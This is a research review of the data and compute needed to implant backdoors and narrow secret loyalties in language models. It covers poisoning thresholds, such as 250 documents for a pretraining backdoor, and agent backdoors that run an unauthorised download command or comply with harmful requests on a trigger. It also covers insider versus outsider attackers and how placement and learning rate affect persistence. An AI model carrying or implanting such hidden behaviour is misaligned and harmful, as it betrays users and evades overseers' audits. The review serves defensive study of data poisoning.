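# The compute and data cost of implanting backdoors and narrow loyalties in language models

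## What is being implanted and how its cost is counted

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, also called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone who can influence the training text can therefore influence what the model does, and it is hard to tell from the finished weights what an attacker added. Security researchers study two kinds of hidden behaviour that training can implant, backdoors and secret loyalties. They also measure how many training examples and how much computing time and money each requires, since this affects who could carry out such an attack.

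### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular cue is present. The cue is the trigger, and what the model does in response is the payload. Suppose a cooking assistant writes its recipes in rhyme whenever a message names the fictional village of Lower Quillby, and otherwise answers normally. The village name is the trigger and the rhyme is the payload. An evaluator who never types the name will see only normal answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that typical evaluations can miss backdoors for this reason.

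A secret loyalty is a trained, undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of one actor, called the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* includes hostile states and AI company executives among the possible principals. A harmless example would be an assistant trained to promote a fictional firm, Harrow Tea, in menus, travel plans and office shopping lists, without its publisher disclosing this.

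*A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies such cases by how wide a range of situations activates the behaviour and how much freedom the model has in choosing its action. The rhyming cook is at the narrow end of both scales, and the tea promoter is near the wide end of both. A model with a narrow secret loyalty falls between them, because it acts on the loyalty only under limited conditions and in a limited way. For example, it might recommend Harrow Tea only to users who are planning a wedding and have not yet settled on the drinks. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models of this kind for study and defined the idea statistically. Outputs that favour the principal become measurably more probable than in the original model when the activation condition holds, and the probabilities are unchanged when it does not.

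The model has more to learn for the wedding loyalty than for the rhyming backdoor, which needs only one association, between a name and a style of answer. For the loyalty, the model must learn to recognise a situation that users can describe in thousands of ways, tell Harrow Tea from a rival firm, and compose a recommendation that fits the conversation. An attacker who wants a precise loyalty also has to add near-miss examples, in which the drinks are already chosen or the user asks about the rival, and the model behaves normally.

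A loyalty may not need more training data than a crude backdoor, even though it seems to be a more complex behaviour. If the principal is well known, a pretrained model already contains much about who it is, what it wants and how its partisans talk, so training may only have to attach that knowledge to a condition. Souly and colleagues leave open whether data requirements grow with the complexity of the behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, add that the same poisoning method may produce either a crude backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, depending on the model's capability. How much training a loyalty requires would then depend partly on the model that receives it.

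### Outsiders, insiders and publishers

An outsider can only slip samples into data that someone else trains on, for instance by posting pages that a developer later collects from the web. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker of this type, who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples at will and also needs the model to behave normally without the trigger. The developer supplies the hardware, so the outsider pays nothing for training. The limiting factor is the number of poisoned samples (documents or conversations made to teach the hidden behaviour) that end up in the training set. The outsider may have to publish many more than that. If a filter let through one document in ten, the outsider would have to publish 2,500 to get 250 into the training set. Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray" because the attacker controls neither the filtering nor the selection. The outsider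 also doesn't decide how much other data goes in or what training comes afterwards.

An insider, such as an employee with access to the training pipeline, controls the whole training run. So does a model publisher, who can be anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to copy), trains it further and releases the result. The number of samples needed barely constrains either of them, because another language model can write thousands of synthetic conversations. A publisher pays for computing time and then has to persuade people to use the model. An insider may run everything on the company's hardware, and the main difficulty is hiding the work from colleagues and keeping it from showing up in logs or data audits. Banerjee and Aarne note that insiders have an advantage here because they can study the company's filters and write samples to pass them.

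Some attackers fall between the two positions. Contractors write part of the data that developers use after pretraining, and users' thumbs-up ratings can feed into later training. These people can influence a more sensitive stage of training than a web poisoner can, but they still control only samples. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also lists misaligned AI systems as possible attackers. The compute and data they would need would depend on their access.

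### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Pretraining starts from random weights and trains a model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller dataset, and developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training means all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so the hardware must hold the model plus, for each weight, a gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and the optimiser's running statistics. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many accelerators as running the model, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

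LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of that. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose scaled product is added on:

W′ = W + γBA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 16, where A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, adjusts about 131,000, or 0.8 per cent as many. The trained matrices form a small file, called the adapter, which a publisher can distribute separately from the model.

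LoRA can save compute without much loss in learning. Thinking Machines found that it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. A few thousand poisoned conversations is a small dataset by that standard, but the company tested ordinary instruction and reasoning data, not backdoors.

### The units

The number of poisoned samples is the simplest measure of cost. A training run that passes over 500 poisoned samples twice produces 1,000 exposures, so a reader comparing two studies has to check whether each one reports samples or exposures.

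The poisoning rate is the share of all training samples that are poisoned. Some researchers calculate it in tokens, since samples differ in length. In a large dataset, a low rate can still mean many poisoned samples. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, a rate of 0.1 per cent means 260 million poisoned tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each (the average length in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues). An attack that needs a fixed rate requires more poisoned samples as the dataset grows, while one that needs a fixed count requires the same number at a lower rate. The rate still matters to defenders in the second case, because it determines their chance of finding a poisoned sample by random inspection. Someone who reads 10,000 documents at random from a set in which one in a million is poisoned has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

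Compute is measured in FLOPs or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and a count of FLOPs measures the work regardless of the machine. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The cost in money is the number of GPU-hours times the hourly rental price, plus the cost of generating the samples. For a sense of scale, *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to backdoors, reports that two passes of LoRA training over 10,000 examples took 1.5 hours on a single GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters.

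A run's FLOP count is its GPU-hours, converted to seconds, multiplied by the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical fraction for large distributed runs. Guessing this fraction can easily make the estimate wrong by half.

### Six per parameter per token, or four

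Where the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D are known, there is a shortcut:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

The forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights, takes 4 FLOP per weight for each token, 2 to carry the error signal back through each layer to the one before and 2 to compute the weight's gradient. D counts every pass over the data, so training for two epochs instead of one doubles the compute. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, Epoch AI counts only the active part. Training a dense model of 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

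LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so it skips computing their gradients, which is one of the three matrix products in training. The total falls to about 4 × N × D, two thirds of the compute for full fine-tuning, even though LoRA can train under 1 per cent of the parameters. The saving isn't larger because the error signal still has to pass back through the frozen matrices to reach the adapters in earlier layers. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) notes that freezing a matrix removes its gradient and its optimiser statistics but leaves the other two products in place.

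LoRA adapters add a small amount of computation. For a square matrix of width n and an adapter of rank r, Thinking Machines counts 2n² + 6nr multiply-add operations per token, against 3n² for full fine-tuning. With n at 4,096 and r at 16, LoRA needs 67.4 per cent as many operations as full fine-tuning, slightly more than two thirds. Training a model of 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with LoRA and 4.8 × 10¹⁷ with full fine-tuning.

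Both rules omit the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text, which can be significant for long documents. They also omit the recomputation in many training programs, which save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again. This adds up to one more forward pass, or 2 × N × D. Fewer FLOP also do not guarantee fewer GPU-hours, as the title of *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) suggests.

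### Twenty tokens per parameter

Most researchers who pretrain a model for an experiment choose the amount of data using a rule of thumb from the Chinchilla study, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. A fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more, and the study found the best results at about 20 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Substituting D = 20N into the formula above gives 120 × N² FLOP, so doubling the number of parameters quadruples the training compute.

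The ratio of 20 is a rough empirical estimate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reported a best estimate of 25.6 in one version of its analysis, with a range it considered consistent with 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found a ratio of roughly 20 with three ways of counting parameters. But *Skaling* (2026), using another collection of training runs, found that the best ratio falls as compute grows.

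Deployed models deviate from the rule much more than these estimates differ from one another. A small model is cheaper to run, so developers keep training it long past the compute-optimal point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, about 95 times what the rule prescribes. A poisoning experiment run at 20 tokens per parameter therefore dilutes its poison far less than a commercial training run would. How much this matters depends on whether the outcome is determined by the number of poisoned examples or by their share of the training data.

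### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. Lamerton and Roger use "activation rate" for the equivalent measure of a loyalty, where a situation replaces the trigger.

Selectivity is how often the model behaves normally on inputs that lack the right condition or principal. It depends heavily on the test inputs. Souly and colleagues separate inputs with no trigger from inputs with a similar but wrong one, which are the harder test. Lamerton and Roger measure selectivity separately for the activation condition and the principal. In the tea example, they would test weddings where the drinks are settled, and then weddings where the user asks about a rival firm. Even 99 per cent selectivity on everyday traffic would mean 10,000 misfires in a million conversations, enough for someone to notice.

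Persistence is how much of the hidden behaviour remains after further training without poisoned samples. An outsider who poisons pretraining data needs the behaviour to persist because the developer will fine-tune the model afterwards. A publisher who releases a finished model needs persistence only if users train the model again.

### Working budgets and measured minimums

Many published figures give a budget that happened to work. The researchers picked a dataset size, trained the model, saw the behaviour and stopped. Such a figure is an upper bound on what the attack needs under those conditions, and a smaller budget might also have worked. To find the minimum, researchers have to lower the budget until the attack fails.

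Souly and colleagues found that one simple pretraining backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, so the threshold for that design lies somewhere between. Lamerton and Roger trained a fixed-trigger backdoor as a comparison, and it began working between 640 and 832 samples. Their narrow loyalty used about 60,000 conversations. They describe the full set as necessary for the activation rate they reached, but they did not retrain on smaller and smaller sets until the loyalty failed to appear. Because 60,000 is only the amount they used and 832 comes from a measured threshold, the factor of about 72 between them does not show how much more data a loyalty needs.

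Even a measured minimum applies only to the behaviour, training method and definition of success that were tested. This design failed with 100 documents, but a better one might succeed with fewer.

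## Experiments that poison pretraining data

The finding that 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked comes from 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues had earlier assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents constant while increasing the amount of clean data.

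### Seventy-two models and one payload

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran each of the 24 resulting configurations with three random seeds, because results can vary by chance between runs.

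The backdoored model was supposed to produce random, meaningless text after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, because the model becomes useless wherever the trigger appears. The experimenters chose it mainly because they could measure it in a raw pretrained model. They could not have done that with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a raw pretrained model tends to continue harmful text anyway. Such a backdoor becomes visible only after a developer has trained the model to refuse.

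To score the attack, Souly and colleagues took 300 excerpts of ordinary text, let the model continue each one with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token. If the n tokens of a text have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 50 if the model chose evenly among 50 tokens at each step. Fluent prose has low perplexity because most of its words are fairly predictable, while random tokens can score in the hundreds. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, continuations without the trigger stayed below about 50 throughout training.

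Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text had visibly degraded. They chose this threshold by judgement, but its exact value matters little because the successful attacks ended with increases above 200. A more serious limitation is that the score is an average, so it doesn't show what share of the triggered prompts produced gibberish and can't be compared directly with an attack success rate.

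### 250 documents at every size

No model learned the backdoor from 100 documents. Models of every size learned it from 250, though the smallest learned it less well. In Anthropic's charts of the 250-document runs, the increase in perplexity reached about 240 for the 600-million-parameter model and roughly 400 to 500 for the larger ones. With 500 documents, the increase for all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. For the larger models, doubling the number of poisoned documents made the backdoor appear earlier in training but did not strengthen its final effect.

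The charts also show how many poisoned documents a model had read when the backdoor began to appear. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models had read about 100 to 125, whether the dataset contained 250 or 500. The smallest model had read roughly 150 to 250. The failed runs with 100 poisoned documents may therefore have fallen only a little short, at least for the larger models. Souly and colleagues did not test this by training a model with a slightly higher total, such as 125.

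The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the 13-billion-parameter model the arithmetic is:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

The same 250 documents make up 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's standard dataset of 12 billion tokens, about 22 times their share of the largest model's dataset. If the attack had needed 0.0035 per cent of the data at every model size, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

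All the poisoned documents followed one pattern and had similar lengths, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of the number of documents from the effect of the amount of poisoned text. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page enters the training data could make the page bigger. A bigger page would help only if the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents.

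Model size and dataset size also grew together in the main comparison, so their effects may be confounded. More clean data might dilute the poison while a larger model learns more from each poisoned document, and the two effects could roughly cancel. The best evidence against this comes from the runs on half and double the standard data, which change the amount of clean data but not the model size. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in all of them, so a fourfold change in clean data made little difference. But these runs covered only the two smaller models and went no higher than 40 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, almost 50 times the highest ratio tested.

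### Switching language in Pythia

Pretraining dozens more models would have been expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied the more detailed questions on Pythia, an open family of language models. Pythia's developers published checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training) along with the optimiser's state at each one, so anyone can restart the original training run partway through and change the data. In most of the experiments, they restarted training of the 6.9-billion-parameter model about halfway through, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches.

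The new payload was a switch from English to German. This is more demanding than producing gibberish because the text after the trigger still has to make sense. It is also easy to score for each prompt, so it can be measured with an ordinary attack success rate.

In one set of runs, the poisoning rate ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent over 300 training steps. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar backdoor success rates, whatever the poisoning rate. At low poisoning rates, models trained on much more clean text before reaching that number, but this made little difference to how well they had learned the backdoor.

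The model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor when they were packed more densely into batches. Training updates a model's weights once per batch (1,024 samples for Pythia), using the average of the corrections computed from each sample. Souly and colleagues poisoned 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the samples in a batch, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. The frequency of poisoned batches made no difference to the number of poisoned samples needed.

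The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates (gradient steps) on poisoned data. At 50 per cent density, 1,024 poisoned samples are spread over two batches and produce two updates. At 10 per cent, they are spread over ten batches and produce ten. Each update starts from weights that the previous one has already changed, so ten updates with fewer poisoned samples each may teach the model more than two with many similar ones. The measurements fit this idea, since denser batches shortened the attack only slightly when it was measured in steps rather than samples. The researchers present it as a hypothesis for others to investigate.

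The distinction between documents and updates would hardly matter to an attacker who posts pages on the web. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered through 260 billion tokens, nearly every one lands in its own batch, so the number of documents is almost the same as the number of updates that include poison. The hypothesis would also help explain why the proportion of poison in the training data matters so little. Clean text can weaken the backdoor only by undoing those updates, and ordinary text almost never contains the trigger.

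Souly and colleagues finally tested whether the amount of clean data a model has already trained on affects how well poisoning works. They took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from just before the end, and trained each on entirely poisoned batches at the same learning rate (the size of each weight update). The attack had a high success rate on every checkpoint after four batches, which contain 4,096 poisoned samples but produce only four updates. With Pythia's original learning rates, the attack needed about the same number of batches, although the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

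At first, poisoned models sometimes switched to German after a similar but wrong trigger, but further training on clean data quickly corrected this. An attacker might therefore prefer the poison to appear early in training, since the later clean data would make the backdoor harder to notice. The backdoor also had little effect on benchmark scores. A backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard tests.

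### From gibberish to commands

These experiments provide little evidence about behaviours that a real attacker would want. Producing gibberish or switching languages in response to a fixed phrase does not require the model to judge a situation or choose an action. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to implant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training than ones that cause a denial of service. The models also did not go through the later training that a commercial developer would apply. When Souly and colleagues tried a small imitation of that training on Pythia, it nearly eliminated the German backdoor.

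*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems. Two of its authors, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, also worked on the 2025 study. The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to train each one as an agent that issues commands on a user's computer. This later training consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a fixed command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server.

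Hu and colleagues used two kinds of trigger: a rare string placed in material the agent reads, and an ordinary-looking type of file path that might occur in a user's own request. They ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the harmful command appeared at least once. The table gives the results after all later training, for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents.

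| Poisoned documents | Model size | Training tokens | Share of tokens | Trigger | Prompts with at least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4B | 100B | 0.00005% | File path | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 1.7B | 40B | 0.001% | File path | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 4B | 100B | 0.0005% | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6B | 15B | 0.07% | Rare string | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7B | 40B | 0.025% | Rare string | 20.8% |
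| 50,000 | 4B | 100B | 0.01% | Rare string | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 4B | 100B | 0.1% | Rare string | 10.5% |
| About 500,000 | 4B | 100B | 0.1% | File path | 92.7% |

The attack failed completely with 250 documents, even on the smaller models. This is the clearest evidence so far that the 250-document figure does not apply to every backdoor. Document length could explain some of the difference, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens. But the best result with 2,500 documents was still only 1.4 per cent, although they contained about 500,000 tokens, more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used in their 250-document runs.

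It is less clear why the attack needed more examples. The model may have needed more to learn a specific command than to learn gibberish. It may also have learned the command from fewer examples and lost it during later training. Testing the model straight after pretraining doesn't show whether this happened, because the model has not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent works. Success rates were often low at that point even for backdoors that worked well after fine-tuning.

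The results also do not show the minimum number of poisoned documents needed for the successful attack. Hu and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger at 250 documents and at about 500,000, and the threshold could lie anywhere between the two.

The runs with 50,000 poisoned documents are far too few to tell whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens, had a success rate of 20.8 per cent, while the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion, had a rate of 0.8 per cent. The difference could mean that share matters, but each figure comes from a single run, and chance had a large effect in these experiments. At the 0.1 per cent poisoning rate with the file-path trigger, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in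 their seed had success rates ranging from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent.

Model size had a more consistent effect. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, with all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens and the same poison, the file-path trigger succeeded 13.1 per cent of the time in the smallest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. Larger models seem to learn more from the same poisoned documents, which would help to offset the extra clean data they normally receive. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model is less than a third the size of the largest in the 2025 study.

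The 92.7 per cent success rate counts the best of 32 attempts; for single attempts, the rate was 50.9 per cent. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where a download command is a natural answer, while the rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks. Success also depended heavily on the wording of the poisoned documents. With the less effective design, the same share of poison and the same file-path trigger gave only 3.2 per cent.

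Where the backdoor worked, it rarely activated without its trigger. The agents never issued the harmful command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and did so in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts when the researchers removed the rare string from its test prompts. The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents, so the models had learned to recognise a type of path rather than specific strings. A narrow loyalty needs similar generalisation, but recognising a type of situation is much harder than recognising a type of file path.

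### A preference without a trigger

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to implant a preference for one company over a competitor. Such a preference is closer to a loyalty than gibberish is, but it has no activation condition. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

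A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the chosen company 52.5 per cent of the time. The lowest dose raised this to 63.7 per cent and the highest to 71.5 per cent. Instruction tuning on clean data then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models.

Graf and colleagues fixed the share of poison, but some of their runs happen to contain similar amounts of it at very different shares:

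| Model size | Share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150M | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3B | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

In the first and last pairs, a tenfold difference in the poisoned share made almost no difference to the result, as expected if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples. The middle pair fits this pattern less well. Model size also varies within each pair, so the comparison is only suggestive. Each experiment drew its poisoned tokens from 40 question-and-answer pairs repeated many times, so the figures count exposures, not distinct samples.

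The success of a fine-tuning attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) depended on the percentage of poisoned samples, so their number alone does not determine the success of every poisoning attack. The percentage can also affect how much the poison harms the model's ordinary performance. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured this harm instead of attack success, and found that predictions on clean text got worse as the poisoning rate rose, though its rates were deliberately higher than those in backdoor studies. Hu and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 per cent, and their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for the clean model.

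## Fine-tuning experiments that vary poisoned and clean data separately

Fine-tuning takes far less computing time than pretraining, so researchers can run enough experiments to vary the number of poisoned samples and the amount of clean data separately. They need to do this to tell whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the data. Suppose a team always fine-tunes on 5,000 examples and raises the number of poisoned ones from 25 to 100. Their share also quadruples, from 0.5 to 2 per cent, so if the backdoor appears at 100, either the count or the share could be the reason. In a second series with 50,000 examples, the backdoor would appear at 100 poisoned examples again if the count matters, and at 1,000 if the share does.

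Researchers who vary poisoned and clean data separately usually fix the number of passes over the data, so a run with more clean data also has more weight updates. An apparent effect of clean data may therefore be partly an effect of longer training.

### A hundredfold change in clean data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. The training set combined ordinary harmless conversations, harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer, and harmful requests without the trigger and a refusal. They raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, shuffled the poisoned samples into it, and took the median of five runs at each setting. The attack success rate rose with the number of poisoned samples and hardly changed with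 the amount of clean data.

The number of untriggered refusals always equalled the number of poisoned samples, so the experiment did not vary every kind of clean data independently. It shows that a large volume of harmless conversation does not weaken the poisoning, but it did not test what happens with fewer refusals to contrast with the poisoned answers.

One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of triggered requests. It behaved normally on every input without a trigger and on 93 per cent of inputs with a similar but incorrect trigger. Its score on easy science questions fell from 95 to 75 per cent, but a model fine-tuned without poisoned samples fell further, to 50 per cent. The clean data therefore seems to have caused most of the decline.

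The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but implanting the backdoor took more poisoned samples than it did with Llama. OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method, so the researchers could not tell whether the method, the learning rate or the model's size was responsible.

They also taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch from English to German, as they had done with Pythia. The success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. That is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09 per cent of the largest. If success depended on the poisoned share of the data, the largest dataset would have needed 100 times as many poisoned samples as the smallest. They ran each setting only two or three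 times near the threshold, and most other settings on the largest dataset only once, so they could have missed a difference of ten or twenty samples.

### Learning rate and the position of the poison

The learning rate mattered much more than the clean data. When Souly and colleagues lowered it sixteenfold on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90. Llama showed the same tendency. At a low learning rate, each poisoned sample changes the weights less, so the attack needs more of them. Only an attacker who controls the training run can choose the learning rate.

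The attack's success also depended on the order of the data, and it worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the run. Poison at the start mostly lost its effect as clean training continued. Poison at the end worked well with 100 or more samples and a constant learning rate, but it did little when the learning rate declined towards the end of the run, as it does in many training schedules.

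With only 20 poisoned samples, the attack left a stronger backdoor when the samples came at the start of fine-tuning than at the end, even though clean training followed them. The clean training seems to have made the model harder to poison afterwards. When the poisoned samples came last, fewer were needed after 1,000 clean samples than after 10,000. The researchers had no good explanation for this. It is an exception to their main result, because the amount of clean data changed the number of poisoned samples required. It also differs from their Pythia experiments, in which the amount of earlier clean pretraining made little difference.

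### A backdoor that needs hundreds of examples

A model that can already write German only has to learn when to do it. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much data it takes to implant a more exact behaviour in Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. The team used LoRA to fine-tune the model as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The trigger was a date in the agent's instructions, and the payload was one fixed, unauthorised command that the agent ran alongside the command the user wanted. The team made a clean and a poisoned version of each conversation, then varied how many of each they used in training.

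The 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. The researchers used four random seeds for each combination in the region where the backdoor began to appear, and counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90 per cent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even where poison made up nearly half the data, but success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

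Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the data does not. The failures below 750 poisoned examples are good evidence that a high share is not enough. They also grouped the runs by share and found no steady trend, since training implanted the backdoor in 22 of 48 runs with 25 to 35 per cent poison but in only 6 of 17 with 35 to 45 per cent. This evidence is weaker, because success still rose overall, from none of 18 runs below 15 per cent to 21 of 24 above 55 per cent. Runs with a high share also tended to have a high count, so this grouping can't rule out some effect of share. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and runs with more of it also made more weight updates, which could have hidden some dilution of the poison.

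Chance had a large effect even well above the threshold. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 99.7, 99.6, 88.6 and 23.1 per cent. The team counted the last two as failures. The runs' final training losses (a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data) differed by less than 0.007, so a developer could not have told from the loss which runs had worked. Success becomes likely at roughly 1,000 examples, but the team did not run enough seeds to estimate how likely.

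The amount of clean data affected selectivity much more clearly. The table covers only the runs in which the backdoor installed. A model counts as selective if it issued the unauthorised command on at most 2 per cent of inputs without the trigger.

| Clean examples | Installed backdoors | Selective models | Median misfire rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
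| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With too few clean examples, the model learned the command but not the condition. Pallakonda and colleagues place the boundary where poisoned and clean examples are equal in number. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors were selective, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. But the poisoned set stopped at 3,181 examples, so it could never outnumber the clean data in the runs with the most clean examples. The sweep therefore can't show whether selectivity depends on the ratio or on having about 2,000 clean examples.

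### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In these experiments, clean data did little to help or hinder installation, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case in which a model could not learn the backdoor without clean data. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the resulting lists, which contained no German. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from output unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

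A model trained on 5,000 of these poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists, which the unmodified model had written for other users, the new model answered in German on 72 per cent of prompts containing the name and on none without it. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture had no effect, so longer training does not explain the change. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones never produced more than 4 per cent German answers.

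The researchers suggest that the model could not separate the name from the number task as the cue for German, because the two always appeared together in the poisoned data. The model linked German mainly to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists contained the task without the name or German, so the model could learn that the name was the relevant cue. The rate stayed at zero when the team replaced the clean lists with unrelated instruction data, which lacked this contrast.

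The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained models to give one user obsolete 19th-century names for birds. When the training data contained only 600 of these examples, at most 10 per cent of the model's answers to that user on other subjects had a 19th-century style. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names for other users raised the figure to 71.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

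In both cases the poisoned examples only indirectly show the behaviour that the researchers later measure. The samples used by Souly and colleagues demonstrate it directly and come with matching refusals, so their model had less to infer. Their finding that clean data has little effect may therefore hold mainly when the clean data is unrelated and the poison is explicit. A narrow loyalty needs near-miss examples, which are clean data closely matched to the poison.

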